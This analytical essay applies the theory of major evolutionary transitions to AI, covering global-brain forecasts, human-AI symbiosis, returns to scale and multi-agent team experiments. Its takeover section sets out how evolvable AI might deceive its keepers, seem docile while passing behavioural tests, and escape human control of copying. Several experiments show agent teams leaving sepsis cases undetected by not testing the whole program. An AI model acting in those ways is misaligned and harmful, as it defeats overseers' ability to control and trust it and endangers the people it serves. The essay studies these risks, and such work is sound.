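None of the three kinds of group meets all the conditions on its own, but people can supply what is missing. In his earlier paper, Rainey pointed out that outside circumstances can create heritable differences in fitness between groups before the groups have evolved any way to reproduce as wholes. Farmers can do this deliberately. A breeder who wants more eggs can keep all the hens from the most productive cages, instead of the individual hens that lay the most, to avoid favouring birds that do well by bullying their cage-mates. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* makes the same point about sports teams and professional organisations, whose members cooperate more when they succeed or fail as a group.

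An owner of AI agents could apply this lesson by scoring whole fleets, copying the best and deleting the rest. Some researchers have already moved a little way towards selecting something larger than the single agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents and lets them produce modified versions of themselves. It inspired the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a score for an agent's whole line of descendants. The designers chose that score and could choose another. Boudry similarly points out that people set the tests that decide which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have offspring.

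Designers can also skip selection between groups. A programmer who wants fifty agents to act as one can give them a common goal, a shared memory and a single coordinator, without first making hundreds of fleets compete. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry and his co-authors note that AI systems could inherit what earlier ones had learned and improve by design, whereas living things wait for useful mutations.

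*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much time this saves in a population whose old behaviour no longer suits its changed environment. Under natural selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start, since the few individuals that have it must first multiply. If individuals can learn and pass on what they learn, the population no longer depends on those few. It adapts faster still if each individual also tries out several variants of itself and keeps the best, as long as learning is effective enough.

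The variants improve quickly only by the standard used to evaluate them, which weakens the analogy with cells and insects. When Lo and Zhao gave their model the wrong target, trying more variants only brought it to the wrong behaviour sooner. The same should hold for merging. Developers who reward agents for acting as parts of one system could produce integration far more quickly than evolution did, while developers who reward them for working independently would get better independent agents. Competition may push developers towards either approach, depending on what they gain from integration, which we cannot infer from the history of cells.

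If humans lost control of which systems reproduce, natural selection would matter more. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich think that people have so far domesticated AI, but they accept in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Natural selection would not automatically make such systems merge, however. In the abstract of their paper on evolvable AI, reprinted by The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that selfish replication in open environments reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. One would expect this from replicators that compete as individuals. They could fuse only if something first sorted them into lasting groups and then suppressed the cheats inside each group.

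## What the theory has been taken to predict: a global brain, a takeover, or a society of minds

The oldest forecasts that all thinking life would merge into one whole date from the 1920s, four decades before Hamilton's rule helped explain when groups fuse. Those forecasts were about humanity. More recently, several biologists and AI researchers have used the theory of major transitions to forecast the future of AI. They disagree about whether any merger will happen and, if so, who will merge with whom.

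### One planet, one mind

The word *noosphere*, from the Greek for mind, means a layer of thought covering the earth, as the biosphere is a layer of life. It came out of discussions in Paris in the 1920s between the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the philosopher Édouard Le Roy.

Vernadsky meant this almost as a geological claim. Living things had already altered the planet's air and rocks, and humans equipped with science were becoming a force on the same scale. He believed that the growth of the brain lay behind this process, and that it had sometimes paused during evolution but never reversed. In a 1945 essay, he described the noosphere as the latest stage in the history of the biosphere. He was confident that it was coming because he thought democratic ideals agreed with the laws of nature, but he held that the outcome depended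 on people. He wrote of humanity acting as a whole, which is a much weaker claim than that it would become one organism.

Teilhard went further in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death. He proposed that matter tends to become more complex and that consciousness rises with complexity. Because the earth is a sphere, he argued, a growing population cannot keep spreading out. People eventually run into one another and have to exchange ideas, until their minds converge on a final unity that he named the Omega Point. He thought humanity was certain to reach it, though some people might refuse to join at the end. He also believed that Omega already existed and was drawing the world towards itself, a claim that no observation of the past could confirm or refute.

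In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described a *metasystem transition*, in which several systems of the same kind come together under a new mechanism that controls them all. His theory doesn't rely on any pull from the future. He arranged the history of minds as a series of such transitions. Control of position is movement, control of movement is the simple reflex, and so on up to human thinking and then culture, which controls thinking. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, an online chapter from the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, explains that these transitions happen because larger combinations can predict their surroundings better and so survive better.

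Most steps on Turchin's ladder add a level of control inside one animal, without merging separate individuals. But he thought that people might one day join their nervous systems to form "super-beings", though he did not think this was certain. He had lived under Soviet rule, and he warned that a society can bind its members so tightly that it destroys the creative freedom that further evolution depends on.

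Two books published in 2000 based their predictions on the gains from cooperation instead. The journalist Robert Wright named *Nonzero* after the non-zero-sum games of game theory, in which both sides can gain. He argued that writing, roads and the telegraph each let people who lived further apart benefit from dealing with one another. Societies that organised themselves to capture those benefits grew, and their neighbours copied them or lost out. Since trade, epidemics and nuclear weapons now connect the whole planet, Wright expected some form of world governance to follow. He called this humanity's destiny in the sense that a poppy seed's destiny is to become a poppy, though not every seed does.

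In *Evolution's Arrow*, the Australian writer John Stewart gave more attention to cheating. His solution is a manager, meaning anything powerful enough to reward and punish the members of a group. Suppose each of ten members can do a job that uses 1 unit of its resources and produces 3, which the whole group shares equally. Whoever does the job gets back only 0.3, so nobody does it, although each member would gain 2 if all ten did. If a manager takes 1 unit from anyone who shirks, shirking becomes the worse choice. The group then gains 20 in total, and the manager benefits because it can keep some of that. Stewart saw managers of this kind at every level of life, from the molecules that came to control others in early cells to the rulers of human states. He thought the next one could span the planet, but only if people understood the trend and decided to continue it.

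The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who collaborated with Turchin, has the best-developed theory. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he argued that as technology lowers the cost of moving goods and information, people can specialise more and depend on partners further away. The economy then becomes more complicated and less stable, so it needs better control, which a worldwide computer network can supply much as a nervous system does for a body. The network can also learn, because people strengthen the links they use, as ants strengthen a trail by walking on it. Heylighen called the result a global brain. In *Return to Eden?* (2015), he judged it likely within a few decades, though he expected serious disturbances on the way, such as failures that cascade through a tightly connected world. He also argued that superhuman intelligence would be spread across all people and their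 machines, without a single AI at the centre.

Heylighen uses "superorganism" more loosely than biologists do, since people who use the network still have their own children and come into conflict with one another. A global brain in his sense could coexist with two hundred states and any number of rival companies.

### A history that happened once

Only Teilhard came close to calling unity inevitable, and his confidence rested partly on his religion. But all six writers projected a past trend into the future, a kind of reasoning the philosopher Karl Popper objected to in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper argued that the evolution of life on earth is a single process, so a description of it is a statement about one history and not a law. We couldn't learn that caterpillars turn into butterflies by watching one caterpillar, however carefully. He added that a trend that has lasted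 for thousands of years can change within a decade if the conditions that sustained it disappear.

Wright fairly replies that parts of this history happened several times. States arose in Mesopotamia, China and Central America largely without contact, and some major transitions, such as the evolution of multicellular bodies and insect colonies, also happened independently more than once. This makes the middle of the trend look much less like an accident. It doesn't support the last step, because no planet that we know of has ever united.

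A defender of the forecasts could also point out that they rest on mechanisms. Popper accepted predictions of that type, provided the forecaster shows that the necessary conditions will continue. That is hard to show for unification. Wright's mechanism works partly through rivalry between societies, which declines as they come closer to being one society. Stewart's manager keeps its subjects honest, but a planetary manager would have nobody above it to keep it honest. Heylighen's falling friction helps distant people cooperate, but it also makes it easier to deal with strangers without joining them.

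Transitions may still be inevitable in a weaker sense. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry held that their transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes an alternative view, that each transition is an accident but some transitions are bound to occur wherever evolution keeps producing new things. Even if this is right, it implies only that larger individuals will appear from time to time, not that one of them will be the last.

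### A takeover without a merger

In April 2026, *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, warned that AI systems may soon evolve in Darwin's sense, because their components, their learning rules and the conditions in which people deploy them can all vary and undergo selection. In its "breeder" scenario, humans set the test and control the copying. Researchers have already bred prompts (the instructions given to a model) this way, and in a project called AutoML-Zero they rediscovered basic ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs built from simple arithmetic. In the "ecosystem" scenario, nobody sets a test, and the variants that remain are those that spread, hold on to computing resources and avoid deletion.

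Their evidence for how an ecosystem would behave comes partly from Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises the results. Self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray rewarded no particular behaviour. Some programs evolved into parasites, which lacked part of the copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts became resistant, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also evolved, but cheats then invaded them.

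The main claim is that the first scenario can turn into the second. AI developers select for intelligence, which helps a system deceive its keepers and escape, whereas breeding cows for milk does not make them better at escaping. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, also warns that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

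An AI could take over without being smarter than people or hostile to them. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, and the cyanobacteria that first filled the air with oxygen made much of the planet uninhabitable for older microbes just by growing. If humans and a fast-copying AI need the same resources, Szathmáry and his co-authors expect the AI to divert those resources sooner or later. Szathmáry fears a new major transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans".

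This is a forecast of takeover, and it could come true without any two AI systems merging. It is also slightly at odds with the convergence argument, because selection in Tierra turned one kind of program into an ecosystem of hosts, parasites and cheats. Müller and colleagues see early signs of larger units in the teams of agents that now work together. But they write that two thresholds remained, because AI systems did not maintain themselves and their deployers' policies still limited open-ended evolution.

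Boudry, the philosopher who thinks they have overstated the danger, accepts most of the biology. He finds Darwinian selection a better argument for dangerous AI than the more common one, that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself and seek power. His objection concerns who does the selecting. His paper with Friederich treats evolution as a matter of degree. The more that intelligent planners direct it, the less it resembles natural selection, and planners can select for docility as easily as for aggression. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

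Müller and colleagues answered in July 2026 that breeding can go wrong even while humans remain in control of it. A breeder of complex AI has to judge it by its behaviour, and behavioural tests miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, ten thousand tests have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, whereas a billion uses will produce about a thousand failures. The team also pointed out that deception gives a system power over people, which could help it gain the ability to copy itself with variation. They stood by their comparison of a possible AI escape to the start of the Covid pandemic, which they said Boudry had misinterpreted. They agreed that the virus had evolved in other animals before it reached humans, whereas evolvable AI may only be at an early stage. The similarity they meant was that people knew the routes to disaster beforehand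 and could have narrowed them with stricter regulation.

They also appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. That is a reason to act on their forecast, but it does not make the forecast more probable. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing and the empirical question of whether developers can select for intelligence without also selecting for escape. Boudry can point to docile systems that were selected for docility, but Müller and colleagues can reply that a system that only seemed docile would have passed the same tests.

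Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that nobody can yet say when a breeder scenario has become an ecosystem. They propose checking five properties of a system:

- whether it can start new copies of itself,
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next,
- whether something makes them vary,
- whether rewards, users or the market select among the variants,
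- how much access it has to the outside world, for example through web browsers or rented computers.

A company's fleet of coding agents might have the last four without the first. On this view, the question about such a system is whether it can become a lineage, which is separate from how capable it is.

### Humans as parts

Rainey forecasts a merger between AI and people. This extends the principle behind breeding hens by the cage. His 2023 paper illustrates that principle with an experiment on two strains of a bacterium that are identical except that one glows red and the other green.

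The experimenters filled sixty small wells with equal mixtures, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the thirty yellowest wells and used each to start two new wells with about a hundred cells apiece. After 35 rounds the communities were still yellow. In a comparison where the experimenters chose the survivors at random, green cells took over every well because they grow faster. The communities could not reproduce as communities on their own, but the experimenters gave them a way to do so by transferring the samples, and this was enough for selection among wells to overcome selection within them.

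Rainey thinks a society could do the same for people and their AI. Its rules might require everyone to carry an AI device, and give each child one whose algorithms come from the parents' devices. Pairs of human and device would then differ from one another, leave offspring and resemble their parents, so selection would act on the pair. In time each partner would come to depend on the other, and the rules would no longer be needed to keep them together. He considers this likely, and thinks it could happen without anyone intending it.

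The slow pace of human generations is a problem. Thirty-five rounds took the bacteria ten weeks, but thirty-five human generations would take about nine centuries, and few people today keep one AI system for even a few years. Unless AI changes much more slowly in future, a child's device would have little in common with the one the child's parents grew up with, so the pair would inherit almost nothing.

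Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in 2025. According to the excerpt in Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), humans and AI could come to function as "an integrated evolutionary individual" on which selection acts as a whole. The division of labour would resemble that of the complex cell. Humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Rainey and Hochberg see early signs in AI's influence on whom people meet and what jobs they get, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. Hochberg says the change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, which led to stable organisms.

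Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) is less reassuring. It starts from the fact that humans made AI, whereas the ancestor of mitochondria came from outside its host. Living things sometimes generate new lineages from their own bodies. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, for example, began as cells of one animal and now pass from devil to devil, evolving as they go. Such a lineage can remain a parasite, or it can become part of its host's way of reproducing, as mutant cells have done in experiments on simple groups of microbes.

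He describes three ways in which AI might become part of an evolving whole:

1. A central or widely distributed AI system persists without reproducing, and shapes which humans do well.
2. AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form partnerships with humans.
3. Children inherit AI from their parents as part of their upbringing.

Only the second and third routes lead to new individuals, and they lead to many, one for each family or partnership. The first comes nearest to a singleton, since one system could end up coordinating human affairs everywhere. But nothing in it reproduces as a whole, so Rainey leaves it largely outside the class of evolutionary individuals, and the theory of transitions applies to it least.

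Rainey adds that the founders of a partnership need not end up in charge of it. Of the two microbes that formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion. Humans could become like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, even though they created their partner.

### A society of minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), a group of researchers connected with Google, call the idea of one enormous mind "almost certainly wrong" in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that if AI follows the path of earlier transitions, it will be "plural, social" and closely entangled with humans.

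They see the history of intelligence as a series of increasingly large societies. They argue that primates in bigger groups evolved more intelligence, that language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and that writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so in their view the system was more intelligent than he was. The link between group size and intelligence is weaker than they make it sound, since a 2017 comparison of more than 140 primate species by Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

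Evans and colleagues also have evidence from AI itself. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this working is something like a debate, with questions and corrections from different viewpoints. The researchers primed and amplified this pattern in experiments and concluded that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Models rewarded only for correct answers developed more of it without being told to. Evans and colleagues infer that stronger AI will come from richer social arrangements, in which agents split into copies, divide a task and recombine the results. They expect billions of humans and eventually trillions of agents to interact, and intelligence to grow "like a city".

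A model that debates internally is still one model, just as a body with many parts is still one animal. The finding shows that good reasoning benefits from several perspectives, but it doesn't show whether those perspectives will belong to one owner or many. The history they give has a similar gap. They say that each earlier intelligence explosion produced a new unit made of smaller ones. If that pattern continued, we would expect still larger units, and showing that these will stay separate would take a further argument.

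Bratton and colleagues developed the forecast in their September 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute. According to Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, they think an agent looks like a single thing but is a temporary combination of models, tools and stores of memory that changes with the task. Software that divides work among several models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. They therefore think the network's intelligence lies in its rules, procedures and precedents, and that it matters little whether a human, an AI or a group fills a given role.

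Neely, a consultant, accepts this for the quality of the work but objects that somebody must still be accountable for the system. His point also bears on whether such a society would stay plural. If the intelligence lies in the rules that assemble the agents, whoever can change the rules has a great deal of power over all of them. A society of minds run through one company's software might have many members and still be under that company's control.

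Some of the same people also take merger seriously. Agüera y Arcas treats AI as a new transition through symbiosis, and counts farming, cities and industry as earlier ones. As evidence, he points to how dependent people have become on technology. If a nuclear explosion in space had destroyed the electrical equipment of the United States in 1924, when half of its households had no electricity, the country would have coped. Today the same event would stop its water, food and transport, and cause mass death. In this dependence, city dwellers are already a little like cells in a body, although, unlike those cells, they still have children of their own.

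In September 2026 he, Bratton, Evans and Alice Guan of Google organised a meeting on such ideas, with partial funding from Google. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* quotes Evans on the possibility that AI "in some sense becomes part of us".

### How one theory gives such different answers

| Forecast | Who merges with whom | Does one agent result? |
|---|---|---|
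| Heylighen: a global brain | All people and their machines, loosely | One planetary network, with no central ruler |
| Müller and colleagues: evolvable AI replaces or dominates humans | Nobody has to merge | Not necessarily; many AI lineages could compete |
| Boudry: AI stays domesticated for as long as people control its reproduction | Nobody | No |
| Rainey and Hochberg: a human-AI individual | Humans with AI | Many such individuals |
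| *Autogenic transitions in individuality*: a new individual made from parts that one lineage generated | Humans with AI that they inherit, or companies with AI that stores their routines | Many; a single central AI is possible but would not reproduce |
| Evans and colleagues: a "plural, social" intelligence explosion | Humans and AI agents, in groups that keep changing | No |
| Bratton and colleagues: general AI from networks of agents | Models, tools and people, through shared software | No single mind |

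None of these authors predicts that rival AI systems will merge until one is left, which is the conclusion of the convergence argument. Yet nearly all of them start from the same theory, which Szathmáry helped to create.

The predictions differ partly because the theory began by combining two ideas, new ways of storing information and units that stop reproducing alone. Language is a new way of storing information, but its speakers still reproduce as individuals. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that critics have long complained that the original list of transitions lacked unity for this reason. Evans and colleagues rely on language and writing as precedents, so they predict a society whose members remain separate. Rainey, who insists that units must stop reproducing alone, relies on mitochondria and predicts fusion. Both predictions are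 reasonable extensions of the precedents chosen.

The theory also doesn't predict what a transition involving AI would do to everyone outside the new unit. Agüera y Arcas observes that complex cells did not replace bacteria, and social insects did not replace solitary ones, which suggests that humans could live alongside whatever comes next. Müller and colleagues cite a harmful precedent, the microbes that oxygen killed.

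The theory offers a list of conditions under which separate units become one, and the forecasters disagree largely because they make different assumptions about which conditions AI will meet. Müller and colleagues assume that humans will lose control of copying, and Boudry assumes that for now they will keep it. Rainey's composite needs the same AI to stay with the same family or company for generations. The forecast by Evans and colleagues depends on institutions in which, as they put it, "power must check power", and which remain beyond the control of any one agent or owner.

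## Returns to scale and division of labour in AI systems

Whether separate AI systems will merge depends partly on whether larger systems do better. Economists describe this in terms of *returns to scale*, which are constant if doubling all of a producer's inputs doubles its output, increasing if output more than doubles, and diminishing if it less than doubles. Division of labour can make companies more productive, as it did for bodies and insect colonies. Yet no company has absorbed the whole economy, and it is unclear whether the reasons apply to AI.

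### Why one large system might cost less

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $10, the total cost per user is $110 with 10 million users, $20 with 100 million, and $11 with a billion. A large developer can therefore undercut a small one, but growth brings smaller savings as the developer gets larger. The first tenfold increase in users saves $90 per user and the next saves only $9, because the cost of serving each user does not fall. Fixed costs are a good reason to expect few developers, but they only weakly support the claim that there will be just one.

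Sharing computing power also saves money. A hundred companies might each need ten chips on average, with a standard deviation of five from day to day. To have enough on nearly every day, each company would have to own about twenty, or 2,000 in total. If their needs vary independently, quiet days at some companies partly offset busy days at others, and a shared pool of about 1,100 would be enough. But the companies can get this saving by renting chips from the same cloud provider while they continue to compete.

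Data is harder to share. A developer with many users can see where its model fails, train it to do better, and so attract more users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes an area where private models could pull ahead of published ones, possibly because their developers can train directly on users' feedback.

Specialisation is the last source of savings. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, illustrate it with a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer with the opposite scores. Their product needs both skills, and the weaker skill limits overall competence, so either of them working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5.

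Copies of one AI model cannot gain by giving each task to the copy best suited to it, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses. Different models might gain this way, but they would not need a single owner. In the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, AI agents bid for the chance to act, earned or lost virtual money according to how much they contributed, and gradually developed specialised roles.

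### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why one big company does not produce everything. He answered that companies and markets are two ways of organising the same work, and that both have costs. Buying from outsiders means finding them, bargaining with them and enforcing contracts. Doing the work inside the company means managing it, and managers make more mistakes as they have more to manage. A company grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from someone else.

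Cheaper communication does not necessarily make companies bigger. It lowers both the cost of managing work inside a company and the cost of buying from other companies, and the best size depends on which falls more. Imas and colleagues cite speculation that AI agents could eliminate the costs of searching for partners and making contracts. By Coase's reasoning, that would favour many small companies trading with one another.

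Their own model concerns the costs inside the company. Output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

*L* × *e*^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

Here *L* is the workers' competence. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The third is the net effect of having colleagues, who produce things one can build on but also take up one's attention. It depends on *c*, how well the workers coordinate. If *c* is below 1, this factor shrinks as the firm grows, and output per worker peaks when

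*m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

The best size is 6 workers for *c* = 0.75, between 16 and 17 for 0.9, and 174 for 0.99. Competence does not appear in this formula, so in the model a more intelligent workforce produces more, but the best firm size stays the same.

If *c* is above 1, there is no best firm size, because every extra worker makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues call such workers "supercooperative". One giant AI firm then supplies everything if the market can absorb any quantity at the same price, but human-only and mixed firms survive if demand is limited. They add that as AI improves beyond the threshold, firms begin to shrink again, since fewer agents can produce all that people want to buy.

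They present these as scenarios, not forecasts. Even the giant firm falls well short of a singleton. Other firms in the model are free to enter its market, so it only breaks even. The model also contains just one type of AI, which anyone can rent, so it cannot show whether rival AI systems would merge.

### When a lead turns into dominance

A best size, or the lack of one, does not settle whether the largest competitor will pull away from the rest. That depends on how size affects growth. A simple model is

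d*x*/d*t* = *ax*^β

where *x* is a competitor's size, *a* sets its speed, and β (beta) describes its returns to scale. If a company spent its output on more copies of its agents, β would be roughly the *c* of the previous model, because the output of a very large firm there is proportional to *m*^*c*.

For β = 1 the solution is *x* = *x*₀*e*^(*at*), where *x*₀ is the starting size. Otherwise it is

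*x*^(1 − β) = *x*₀^(1 − β) + (1 − β)*at*

Suppose that *a* is 1 for both competitors, and that one starts at size 2 and the other at size 1.

| Returns | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (β = 1) | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Increasing (β = 1.5) | 1 | 23.3 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Diminishing (β = 0.5) | 1 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Diminishing (β = 0.5) | 10 | 41.1 | 36.0 | 1.14 |

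With constant returns, the leader stays twice as large as the follower. With diminishing returns, its relative lead shrinks, although the absolute difference grows from 1 to about 5. With increasing returns, the leader becomes infinitely large at *t* = 1.41, when the follower has reached only 12. In practice, some limit outside the model, such as energy or customers, would stop the leader's growth before then. By the time it did, the leader might already be able to shut the follower out.

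A leader can also win under constant returns if it keeps growing at a faster percentage rate. If its *a* is 1.1 and the follower's is 1, the ratio rises from 2 to 5.4 by *t* = 10 and continues to rise. With the same advantage under diminishing returns (β = 0.5), the ratio settles at only 1.21. So in this model, a lead becomes dominance only if returns are increasing or the leader's percentage growth rate stays higher.

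### Would AI remove the limit on size?

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, would remove most of Coase's limit on company size. Employees' interests differ from their employers', so they may hide information or put their careers first, and the company has to pay for supervision. These costs grow faster than the number of employees. If all the workers were AGIs aligned with the chief executive, most of these costs would vanish and the company could grow much bigger. On efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything.

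One of the gains on Dai's list comes from merging monopolies. Suppose one monopoly makes a chip for $2 and another builds it into a device at no further cost, and that the number of devices sold, in thousands, is 10 minus the price in dollars. If each company sets its own most profitable price, the chip costs $6, the device costs $8, and 2,000 people buy one. If the companies merge, the most profitable device price is $6, they sell 4,000, and their combined profit rises from $12,000 to $16,000, so customers and owners both gain. But the companies could get the same result without merging if the chipmaker agreed to sell at cost in return for a fixed fee, and AI might make such contracts easier to write.

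Dai thought that some countries might therefore nationalise their whole economy and put it under one AGI, so as to out-compete countries unwilling to do the same. This could plausibly produce very large units, but if it worked, rivals would have a strong incentive to copy it, and countries that had all done so would have gained nothing on one another. One of them could dominate only if it started with a big lead or if returns kept increasing beyond the size of a country.

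Millidge expects AI systems to keep growing exponentially for much longer than human organisations do, because they could share their internal states directly. He puts the speed at terabytes per second, compared with about a word a second for people.

Both arguments concern some of the disadvantages of size. Workers who share a goal may still not know what the others are doing, or may all do the same job and leave another undone. Several groups have measured how much these problems matter for AI.

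### When teams of agents beat one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations across nine models, five ways of organising the agents and six benchmarks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) gives the main result as teams helping when a single agent was weak, but doing harm once it could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks alone. One explanation is that a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for the others to correct, while coordination takes just as much work. According to Imas and colleagues, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent on tasks that required planning in sequence.

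In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose with the number of agents, peaked and then fell. The amount of text the agents processed grew with the square of their number, as expected if every agent reads what every other agent writes. If each agent writes one message per round, 5 agents would read 20 messages in total and 50 agents would read 2,450.

Better organisation can greatly increase the group size at which performance peaks. In the experiments in *Agensh* (2026), groups of agents had six hours to reproduce complex software, and were scored by the share of tests that the result passed. The average score over five programs was 19.3 per cent for one agent, 20.7 for 8, 26.5 for 32 and 28.8 for 128. On the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 50.9 with 128 and 55.1 with 1,024. Adding agents beyond 128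 still helped, but the eightfold increase to 1,024 added only about four points. Returns diminished steeply, although the remaining tests may also be harder to pass.

Part of the reason may be that agents gain little from building on earlier work. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents with the simple alternative of making many independent attempts and keeping the best. Someone who makes ten times as many attempts as a rival has ten-to-one odds of holding the best one. The agents kept improving with more computing power, but in the long run no faster than independent attempts would. Past a certain point, starting separate sessions was more efficient than extending one.

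*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares ways of dividing a hundred agents into equal teams, and finds that the best team size lies between one agent and a hundred. Teams of ten copies of a small model with 27 billion parameters also overtook agents running a frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol, at the same cost. The comparison priced the small model by computing time and the frontier model by its list price for text, which may include a profit margin. If this holds more widely, a competitor with a weaker model can make up some of the difference by organising its agents well.

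Copies of a model have a particular weakness at dividing labour. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each chose between two services, A, which could handle six jobs, and B, which could handle two. The agents could not see each other's choices, and they received identical prompts, including a record showing that A, which had been out of order, was working again. In all 24 runs of one version, every agent chose A, so they completed six jobs and left B idle. Each agent had used the evidence sensibly, but completing all eight possible jobs required some of them to choose B, and they had no information about which ones should. Cells with the same genes solve this problem by responding to signals from their neighbours.

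Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one AI agent or a team of nine copies to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, one copy acted as project manager and gave each of the other eight a piece of the program. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide which aim to sacrifice.

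The teams sacrificed more patients than the lone agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the lone agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. The gap did not always grow with capability. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

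The copies had no conflicting aims, but each kept to its own piece of the work, so they were less likely than a lone agent to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, or fix the problem once they noticed it. In the sepsis task, allowing for these three behaviours cut the lone agent's average advantage across all the models from 24 points to 4. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best results came from putting one copy in charge of overall safety and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work.

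This is evidence against the idea that shared goals remove nearly all the disadvantages of size. It does not show that these disadvantages are permanent, since a modest change in organisation removed most of them. It also does not test Millidge's point, because the agents could exchange only messages and files, not their internal states.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that did have different people to serve. In 77 scenarios, several users needed the same limited resource, and either one agent served them all or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The figures for the computing budget and the software queue are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out.

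| Shared resource | One agent per user | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8, given a lead agent that ranked jobs by value |
| Queue for a software release | 81% | 92% | 97%, with a lead agent and a list of priorities |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3%, with firmer booking instructions |

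Separate agents also became more passive in larger groups. When the group grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything with the computing budget fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In a fourth setting, where users shared a food order or booking, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. With separate agents, the request had nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often not yet read the message.

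The single agent's advantage is a real pressure towards centralisation and, unlike Dai's argument, is based on measurements. But the last column of the table shows that agents with a common procedure can do as well or better without merging. In the computing task, a lead agent that could only give advice was enough. Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be nobody able to provide such an agent when agents meet by chance in a shared workspace.

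### Do leads in AI compound?

The growth model can be used to test whether leading developers are pulling away. If two competitors have the same *a* and β, the smaller follows the same curve as the larger and reaches each size a fixed time later. In the earlier example, this delay is 0.59 for increasing returns, 0.69 for constant returns and 0.83 for diminishing returns. A constant delay is therefore compatible with any kind of returns. If the delay keeps growing, the leader is on a faster curve, and if it shrinks, something is helping the follower catch up.

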